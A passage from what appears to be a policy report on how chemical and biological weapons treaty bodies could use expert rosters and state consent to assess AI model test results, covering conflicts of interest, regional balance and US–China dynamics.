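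Another useful rule comes from the UN panel on AI, which allows no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer. A few companies and institutes employ many of the specialists in this field, so a similar limit would protect the roster's independence better than a general promise to be impartial.

The OPCW's working group on AI is the closest precedent in subject matter, and it shows that a treaty body can involve companies. According to the OPCW, its members included employees of Google DeepMind, the software firm Chemical.AI and the chemical information service CAS, and its chair worked for the consultancy Accenture. Another Google DeepMind employee spoke at the first meeting. The lists of members and invited speakers include nobody from an AI safety institute.

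### Finding the people

The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* records the view of participants in the Trieste rehearsal that a temporary group on AI and biology would need experts in virology, microbiology, biochemistry and AI models, and people who work where AI and the life sciences meet. A joint roster would also need synthetic chemists. It should include at least a few people who know how to run a controlled trial, because none of the skills listed at Trieste would prepare someone to explain to a delegate why a result of 4 successes against 5 settles so little.

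A roster of 40 people, sorted into five skills and the UN's five regional groups, would average fewer than two people for each of the 25 combinations. Some combinations might have nobody, such as AI testers from a region without an institute. A team of four can't cover all five regions anyway. It would be better to balance the roster as a whole across regions and choose each team for its skills, with a rule that its members never all come from one region.

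Experts are usually chosen from names put forward by governments. The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025, since revised, gave each state 60 days to nominate one person to the Review Group and allowed it to nominate several for the Reporting Committee. Nominees could come from universities, companies or military organisations, provided they were citizens of states parties. Government nomination makes it harder for a state to dismiss the experts later, but a government can leave out its best specialist because she has criticised it or because its officials have not heard of her. An open call, with governments free to add names, would reduce both risks.

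On the chemical side, the Director-General could then choose the experts under her existing power to create temporary groups. The BWC has no equivalent official, and picking scientists would be an uncomfortable task for the ISU. One paragraph of the October 2025 draft might help, since it would have the ISU facilitate requests for views from a "balanced and regionally diverse set" of experts, within its existing resources. The same draft proposes an informal network to help countries fill in their yearly forms, with experts whom governments nominate and fund voluntarily. If states adopt those paragraphs, a list of biologists and AI testers could start as a similarly informal, voluntary arrangement.

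### The argument over balance

On 18 August 2026 the Working Group tried to agree on three bracketed phrases about the membership of the science mechanism, covering equitable geographical distribution, gender balance, and equal opportunities for men and women to take part. According to the United Nations transcript, Niger wanted the first phrase to say "representation" and to require it as an outcome, because "due reflection" required only an effort. Most speakers agreed with Niger about representation. Iran and Russia preferred "equal opportunities" to "gender balance", China could accept either, and the United States opposed all three phrases.

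On the last day, Pakistan proposed compromise wording from a small group, but it had less support than the original, and the paragraph was left unresolved. Spain said that "gender balance" had already been a concession and that it would not dilute the phrase further. Panama argued that regions have different vulnerabilities. Uganda's delegate made the most concrete case. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, he said that Uganda has frequent disease outbreaks and that he would be shocked if experts discussed them with nobody there to represent countries like his.

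Uganda's point is a scientific argument as well as a political one, because someone who has worked through outbreaks knows which laboratory steps are hard without reliable power or supplies. But the wording would settle less than the debate suggests, because with 25 seats for 189 countries, most will have no one on the committee whatever the text says. The OPCW's board balances geography and gender informally, according to UNIDIR, and the academies in Trieste simply invited a mixed group, whose officers came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Iran and Argentina, among other countries.

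A roster's organisers could follow those examples and publish the make-up of the list each year. They would need to say whether they were counting members by nationality or by where their employers are based. The OPCW's AI group had members from 14 countries, but their listed employers were in only 12, presumably because some members work abroad. Nine of the 15 members had employers in Western Europe, Canada or the United States, and none had an employer in Eastern Europe. The group may well have looked more diverse by nationality.

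### What to do about an undeclared interest

The same afternoon in August, delegates reached a paragraph under which each expert would be asked to give the ISU a statement about any activity that could affect their impartiality, or appear to. Ambassador Meyer, in the chair, repeatedly asked who is to blame if an expert secretly holds shares in a big biological company, the expert or the government that nominated them. He said he had to sign such a declaration before becoming an ambassador, but his own ministry could punish him for a false one.

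Nobody fully answered him. Russia said that the nominating state was responsible and that its good faith was a sufficient guarantee. It also feared that groundless accusations could block the experts' work. Cuba saw no way to verify a declaration. India noted that the issue had caused concern under the CWC and suggested making statements voluntary. Panama replied that this could undermine the whole mechanism.

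Other states proposed practical fixes. France wanted experts to declare their interests before appointment, so that states could reconsider appointing them, and Peru wanted this duty to continue throughout the term. Peru's addition is sensible because people change jobs. One member of the OPCW's AI group moved from a military academy to a university soon after the group's work ended. Britain suggested that the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who had filed an incomplete or inaccurate declaration.

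The October 2025 draft went further than any of this. An expert would report a conflict of interest to the mechanism's chair, who would inform the other members and could ask the expert to stay out of the matter. Members could also report one another. The chair and vice-chairs could suspend or dismiss anyone who breached the code of conduct. Germany's delegate recalled in August that earlier wording on consequences had disappeared during the negotiations, so delegates had themselves created the gap Meyer was asking about. CBW Events reports that the question remained unresolved that day and mentions no settlement later in the week.

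The OPCW's experience partly answers Russia's fear of false accusations. Its board has a similar rule, under which a member with a conflict of interest can be asked to leave one activity or all the related ones. Poland's delegate, who had worked with that system, said they had never seen a state abuse it to attack a member's impartiality. This is one diplomat's recollection, but it is more specific than India's remark about the CWC. Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has sat on advisory committees, adds that experts take declarations seriously because they can lose future posts and funding over a false one.

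Meyer's question could be easier to answer for a roster than for a committee. The roster's keeper would stop calling on the expert, and a new reader would check any opinion the expert had helped to write. This would not require punishing a government or proving that the expert had lied on purpose.

### Vetting, training, calling up and paying

Security vetting is harder than checking a CV, because each government clears people for its own secrets. The United States and China would be very unlikely to clear each other's virologists. Most people on the roster would therefore read only restricted summaries, and the sending government would decide who could see a closed annex. That weakens the roster's main attraction, that outsiders from several regions could confirm that a summary is fair. A government that wanted to be believed could remove the classified parts of the annex and let uncleared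 readers see the rest under a secrecy agreement.

Readers would also need a rule about using AI tools. The OPCW's AI group used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn members' contributions into draft text, which was reasonable for a public report. But someone reading a confidential finding about a Claude model or a competitor's model shouldn't paste it into Claude.

Training could use findings that are already public. The organisers might give the 2025 laboratory trial to several teams of four and ask each for a one-page opinion. Chemists and biologists would learn why the interval around the headline figure matters more than the figure itself, and AI testers would learn what a National Authority can act on. If the teams reached very different conclusions, the organisers would find out before the roster had to assess a new finding. Governments with institutes could host these exercises, as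 several governments now train people for the Secretary-General's roster.

Calling up experts should take days, but the BWC talks show how easily it could take longer. Under a paragraph agreed on 21 August, the Review Conference would keep a list of up to ten replacements for the Reporting Committee. The ISU would tell all states about a vacancy, and they would meet informally to fill it. In the United Nations transcript, the United States and Russia still disagree about whether replacements had to come from the Review Group. A procedure involving every state may suit an appointment that lasts years, but not one that involves two days of reading. The roster's keeper could instead draw names by lot from experts with the right skills and no conflict of interest, which would also stop the sender from choosing friendly readers. There is a small precedent in the October 2025 draft, which would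 have used a lottery to decide which of the first experts served shorter terms.

Leaving the work unpaid would also affect independence, because the people who could afford to do it would mostly be those whose government or company pays their salary. Paying for reading is fairly cheap. Six findings a year, with four readers spending two days on each, would take 48 days and cost €38,400 at an assumed €800 a day. That is less than half of what South Korea gave the OPCW in March 2026, though training and travel would add to it. A common fund, like the one planned for the BWC's Reporting Committee, would be better for the roster than a single sponsor. Given the OPCW's current arrears, the roster would also need some money in reserve.

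### People who work for AI companies

An employee of the developer may be the only person who knows whether the testers used a model properly, or whether a fault they found still exists, so excluding company staff altogether would make the readings worse. The American delegate made the general point in August, saying that an expert with no conflict of interest might have less valuable input. But an employee may own shares whose price depends on the model, and even a scrupulous one will have spent months hearing colleagues explain why the model is safe.

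Such overlaps are ordinary. In the OPCW's AI group, for example, two members worked for Chemical.AI and CAS, which sell the kind of synthesis-planning software that the group recommended the Secretariat keep track of. Readers of that recommendation would want to know about this interest, though it doesn't suggest that either member did anything wrong, and both probably understood the tools better than most of their colleagues.

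The hypothetical trial of 60 chemistry graduates, in which the summary left out the name of an unreleased model, is a good case for testing the possible remedies. Suppose the roster includes one employee of the model's developer and one employee of a rival.

Disclosing a reader's conflict of interest would do little on its own, because delegates would learn that the reader works for an AI company but not how much to discount the reader's opinion. If a reader openly declared an interest in a particular finding, everyone could also guess whose model it concerned, so the roster's keeper would have to hold the declaration in confidence until the model's release.

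Strict recusal excludes experts with a conflict of interest, but it also loses their knowledge and can leave very few people. SecureBio's staff work under an agreement with Anthropic, Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has funding commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an institute's own testers have an interest in defending their trial. If all of them were excluded, along with former employees who still hold shares, the remaining AI specialists might not fill a team. Separating the role of giving evidence from that of judging would help. The developer's employee could answer the readers' written questions about the model but take no part in the opinion. A rival's employee should stay out entirely, because they have a reason to be harsh and should not see a competitor's unreleased work. The keeper could leave all company staff out of any team that reads about an unnamed model, to avoid revealing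 the developer.

In a paired review, a company specialist and an independent one would each write an opinion before seeing the other's, and the treaty body would receive both. This should work for questions of method, such as whether the harmless substance was a fair substitute, because both can examine the same evidence. It is less reliable when the company specialist says that the developer has fixed the fault, because the independent reviewer cannot check this and will probably defer. Someone with access inside the company would have to confirm the fix, as METR might at Anthropic, or the institute would have to repeat the test. Pairing also requires twice as many experts, who are scarce.

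The best rule for findings about a named company's model is probably to let its employees supply facts but not sign the opinion. Company employees could still help judge findings about how the whole field is changing, with no more than one from each company on a team and their employers named beside their signatures.

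## Keeping states' consent when institutes and companies take part

A roster with sensible rules on company staff could still fail if a government refuses to let institutes or companies take part. The BWC Working Group acts by consensus, so one refusal may be enough to block the roster there. OPCW members also seek consensus, but the CWC lets them decide matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, so a single government is less able to block a decision.

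Governments could object on at least five grounds. Nobody appears to have formally asked them to accept AI test results, so the best guide to their likely answers is what they have said about AI governance, export controls and scientific advice.

### Only states speak in treaty bodies

Russia opposes letting observers address BWC meetings, and Iran wants governments to consider scientific advice before it reaches a Review Conference. Both positions rest on a serious principle, that a treaty binds governments and they answer to one another for what their delegates say. A company has not signed the treaty and has a product to sell. If Anthropic may address the Working Group about AI, a vaccine maker or a defence contractor could ask for the same right, and a country with one delegate in Geneva would have to deal with several well-staffed corporations as well as 188 other governments.

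That is a good reason to keep companies out of decisions, but a briefing doesn't decide anything. States have also accepted that outsiders can inform them. CBW Events notes that delegates agreed long ago that the scientists in the proposed BWC science mechanism would act as individuals. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that some participants at the February session, including the chair, recognised that a scientific finding differs from a political decision.

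A government that submits a finding on a company's behalf should state whether its own testers repeated the work, so that it doesn't appear to endorse a claim it hasn't checked.

### Institutes answer to their own governments

An institute's staff can't decide on their own to brief a rival power. AISI's government has narrowed the institute's work to security, and the American office coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Both governments will want to control what staff tell Russia and China. Russian and Chinese delegates will wonder what a ministry focused on security left out of the briefings.

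The US also objects on principle to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejects "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The US called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" in an official statement in 2025. It also stayed away from the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

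Rivalry with China makes this harder. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the US administration's AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a policy action. An American tester who wanted to brief a meeting that included Chinese delegates would have to explain how the briefing served the plan.

Still, these statements reject control, which a briefing does not involve. American policy is also more welcoming on the BWC than on AI governance. The United States (2025) has invited other countries to join its AI initiative on the treaty, and its delegation favours yearly scientific reports. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating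 on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that officials were still discussing with allies joint responses to some security threats.

The United States would probably accept a factual briefing but refuse anything resembling a common standard. How much information it would clear for a briefing is less certain, given September's dispute over British access to new models. An institute can't become independent of its ministry just for a treaty meeting, but each summary can name the ministry and whoever cleared the text, so that delegates know whose account they are reading.

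### A few countries hold the results

Perhaps half a dozen governments could run a serious test of a leading AI model, and the American and British institutes have had most of the early access to the main American models. More than 180 members of each treaty would have to accept test results for models they can't obtain, often based on questions they can't see.

States have good reason to be cautious. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Most countries had no way to check. The US and Britain invaded the next month, and investigators never found the laboratories. A claim that an AI model helps terrorists make a virus could come from the same two governments and be almost as hard to verify.

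In related debates, India and China have both asked for more equal treatment. In August, India suggested that any BWC verification arrangement should apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that position after the September summit with the US, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

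China took a similar line at the OPCW's seminar on AI in Shanghai in June 2025, which drew participants from 29 countries. DGE Europe reports that it made three proposals:

- CWC members should support multilateralism and reach a global consensus on complying with the treaty.
- They should cooperate fairly on building the capacity to comply, with special attention to developing countries.
- They should promote responsible use of technology within a "trustworthy and controllable" system of governance.

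DGE Europe's article promotes gambling sites, so its wording is less reliable than an official text. As reported, the proposals don't mention test results. China could support briefings as a form of help to developing countries, but it could also object that a network it doesn't belong to had set the terms.

Countries without an institute would be no better informed if they refused a briefing, because they would still depend on system cards. Some could repeat tests on open-weight models, and readers from a joint roster could compare a summary with its closed annex. But most countries can't repeat tests on closed models, so the objection is largely right for those results.

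### Briefings could justify refusing technology

Both treaties ban weapons and commit their members to cooperate on peaceful science. Under Article X of the BWC, members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. They must also avoid hampering one another's development when they apply the treaty. Under Article XI of the CWC, members make a similar promise for chemistry and may not maintain trade restrictions incompatible with their obligations under the treaty.

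Article X began in a 1971 draft from the Soviet bloc, according to *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint that draws on interviews with delegates and other specialists. Non-aligned countries then proposed a duty to cooperate on developing and applying biological discoveries. The promise of cooperation gave countries with no interest in biological weapons another reason to join.

Many members now accuse richer ones of breaking it. The complaints often come from the Non-Aligned Movement, which consists largely of low- and middle-income countries. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that sanctions, especially American ones, keep out medical and biological supplies. During the protocol talks of the 1990s, some states called export controls discriminatory, particularly those coordinated by the Australia Group, an informal group of governments. Some wanted to remove all restrictions on transfers between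 members. The accused governments reply that they provide a lot of help and don't block legitimate trade.

AI test results could make this dispute worse. Suppose an institute told delegates that models now help trained biologists get past a difficult step in altering a virus. An exporting government could cite the briefing when refusing a university in Havana a DNA synthesiser or the use of a cloud laboratory, and a developer could cite it when refusing the university an account. The university's government could not appeal to any body within the BWC. According to the preprint, most current proposals for a cooperation mechanism under Article X would help arrange assistance but would not rule on refusals.

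A recent American rule shows how controls aimed at one country can affect others. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips to stop Chinese companies from using them through data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the US, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report on the news aggregator HeadTopics. Although the rule is unrelated to biological weapons, it gives Brazil, whose ambassador chairs the Working Group, a recent example of losing easy access to technology because of what another country might do.

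Exporting governments can already refuse licences on the basis of secret assessments that nobody else can challenge. Importing countries can at least dispute a published finding that has a comparison group. For example, if a government had justified a refusal by citing the danger from beginners with chatbots, the importing country could have pointed to the inconclusive result of the 2025 laboratory trial.

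The August session also produced wording that might help. A small group on sanctions and other trade restrictions, led by India and Norway, rewrote a paragraph on restricting transfers to recall understandings from earlier Review Conferences. Delegates then accepted the paragraph, except for one sub-paragraph that remained open. A briefing could repeat the agreed wording without committing anyone to something new. An offer of practical help would be more persuasive. If states adopted Cassidy Nelson's suggestion to treat secure access to AI models as assistance under the treaty, a country that received this access along with a warning would have less reason to call the warning a pretext.

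### A finding could read as an accusation

If the American office's halt on publishing assessments exempts foreign models, the only American findings to reach Geneva could be about Chinese models. China's delegates would then take those findings as an accusation, however neutrally they were worded.

One BWC member has already treated another's scientific cooperation as evidence of a treaty violation. In 2022 Russia alleged that US-supported public health laboratories in Ukraine were breaking the ban on biological weapons. It called for consultations among members under Article V, which had happened only once before, and made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Ukraine and the US replied that the laboratories did legitimate, publicly documented work. Several other countries called such partnerships a prime example of the cooperation promised in Article X and warned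 that the allegations could discourage it.

The United States therefore has as much to fear from careless wording as China does. A public finding that an American model helped experts design a pathogen would be useful in a hostile complaint. A government that expected such a complaint might tell its institute to stop publishing, or to stop testing whether models give this kind of help.

A test of a company's model isn't evidence against the company's government. Institutes could make that easier to see by running the same test on models from several countries and reporting the results together. They could also borrow from *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Zakaria and Naik, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council about judging whether countries obey the treaty. It proposes a graded scale to separate countries that lack the capacity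 to comply from those that choose not to, and an appeals process for countries that dispute their rating.

A briefing could distinguish a developer that hasn't yet added a safeguard from one that has refused to. The developer's government could see the briefing two weeks early and attach a reply. Some governments would use those weeks to press for softer wording, so the institute that ran the test should decide what goes in its summary.

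### Ways of gaining consent

None of the designs in the table meets all five objections. The last three matter most if the BWC talks fail.

| Design | Objection it meets best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary national reports | Only states speak | Candour, because each government edits what it says about its own companies |
| A contact point in each state | Institutes answer to ministries | Reach, because countries without specialists may be unable to use what they get |
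| Joint testing by rival institutes | A finding reads as an accusation | Candour, because neither side would use its most revealing tests |
| Shared testing capacity | A few countries hold the results | Reach, because it covers only models that outsiders can obtain |
| A coalition outside the treaties | None directly; it proceeds without the objectors | Reach, because the most distrustful countries stay out |
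| The 1925 Geneva Protocol | Briefings could justify refusing technology, though only by leaving the dispute behind | Reach, because it bans the use of weapons but not their development |
| The UN's scientific panel on AI | A few countries hold the results | Candour, because it would depend mostly on published work |
| The US–China dialogue | A finding reads as an accusation | Reach, because only two governments take part |

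Voluntary national reports would need the least new agreement. Each government with an institute would describe its tests once a year, under its own name. The BWC has tried something similar for Article X, with a 2011 Review Conference encouraging members to report every two years on the cooperation they provide. By 2024 only 12 members had done so, along with the EU and an international donor partnership, and together they had produced 39 reports. Low participation would matter less for AI, since about ten reports could cover most of the countries that run tests. A greater problem is that governments would be tempted to leave out bad news about their own industries. A fixed list of questions would help, because readers would notice a blank answer.

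Contact points of the kind INHR recommends would let ministries keep control of what information crosses their borders. They could be modelled on the BWC's assistance database, where anyone can see offers of help but only states parties can see requests, partly because a request can reveal a country's weaknesses. Institutes could likewise publish a list of what they can explain or test. A health ministry in Niger could then ask privately whether a finding matters for a disease it deals with, though institutes would still give allies fuller answers than rivals.

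Joint testing by institutes from rival countries would build the most trust. American and Chinese testers could run the same test, using a harmless substitute, on one open-weight model from each country and publish both sets of results. Few delegations could call the finding propaganda if the results agreed, and any disagreement would show delegates how much depends on the method. Neither team would want to show the other its hardest questions or its best ways of getting past safeguards, so the joint test would probably understate what the models can do.

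There is some groundwork for such a test. NTI and Concordia AI's working group is already looking for common ways to report results. An unofficial dialogue on AI and national security has run for at least seven years, and Brookings' *From Geneva* lists AI-enabled biological risks among the two countries' shared concerns. But Bruun and colleagues record that no Chinese company had endorsed the EU's voluntary code of practice by January 2026. The code is the main European scheme for assessing such risks, and under it developers assess chemical and biological dangers by default.

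Shared testing capacity would address poorer countries' complaint most directly, because their own scientists would run the tests. A regional centre in, say, Brazil or Indonesia could test open-weight models and publish the results. It would need specialists, money and computing power, and the November chip rule might require an American licence for the hardware. The centre could rent computing power from an American company instead, but some members would then question its independence. The centre would also give more people access to test questions and methods for removing safeguards, so it should begin with harmless substitutes.

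A coalition outside the treaties could move faster and share more, and the American position leaves room for work with allies. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 shows how hard it is to get the right members. Sixty-two states, including China, signed its declaration, along with the EU and the African Union. Britain and the United States, which had the most testing experience, did not sign. Britain cited national security and global governance. France had not invited Russia. A coalition on weapons tests could easily have the opposite membership, with both main testers and few of the countries that need their results. Such a coalition would suit a first exchange of sensitive findings, if its members later sent a cleared version to both treaty bodies.

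### If the BWC talks fail

On the last day of the August session, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious alternative. The protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, so its parties could work on investigating alleged attacks and on scientific advice for investigators. Because the protocol has no equivalent of Article X, negotiators would not have to balance a science mechanism against one for cooperation.

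Institutes would have less to contribute there. Investigators might want to know what traces an AI-assisted attack would leave, but laboratory trials of beginners are about making weapons, which the protocol doesn't cover. The protocol also has no permanent office, so willing governments would have to organise and pay for the work. Non-aligned countries would have good reason to oppose the move, because richer members would get the security measures they want without the promise of technology that accompanied them in the BWC.

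The UN's new scientific panel on AI has a broader membership, drawn from many regions, and one of its two co-chairs must be from a developing country. Its mandate covers only non-military AI, so it could not report on state weapons programmes, though it could probably report on individuals misusing commercial chatbots. It has no special access to unpublished tests, so it could explain the evidence to every UN member but add little to it.

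The US–China dialogue has the opposite strengths. The two governments agreed to start it in May 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol to stop non-state actors from getting powerful models, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. They held the first talks in September as part of their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. At their summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

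Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent listed the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible topic for the US-China talks. In November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange could lead to joint testing, and because it would be private, neither government would have to defend its companies in front of 187 others.

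But the US–China warning channel may never carry capability evaluations, because an evaluation is not an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with events such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and suggested that technical staff might work through existing safety institutes. If they did, the institutes would at least have a reason to talk regularly.

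Trade disputes could also disrupt the dialogue. China objected to the November chip rule, which came three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. At the meeting, Xi still called for more communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new curbs will test the truce between the two countries.

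Other treaty members could lose even if the dialogue succeeds. The two governments might decide that limiting open-weight releases is the best way to keep powerful models from terrorists. Countries without their own developers rely on those models for research and for any testing they do themselves. These countries would have no say in the decision and might never see the evidence behind it. To reduce that risk, Washington and Beijing could send BWC and OPCW members a short joint summary after each round, but neither appears to have offered this.
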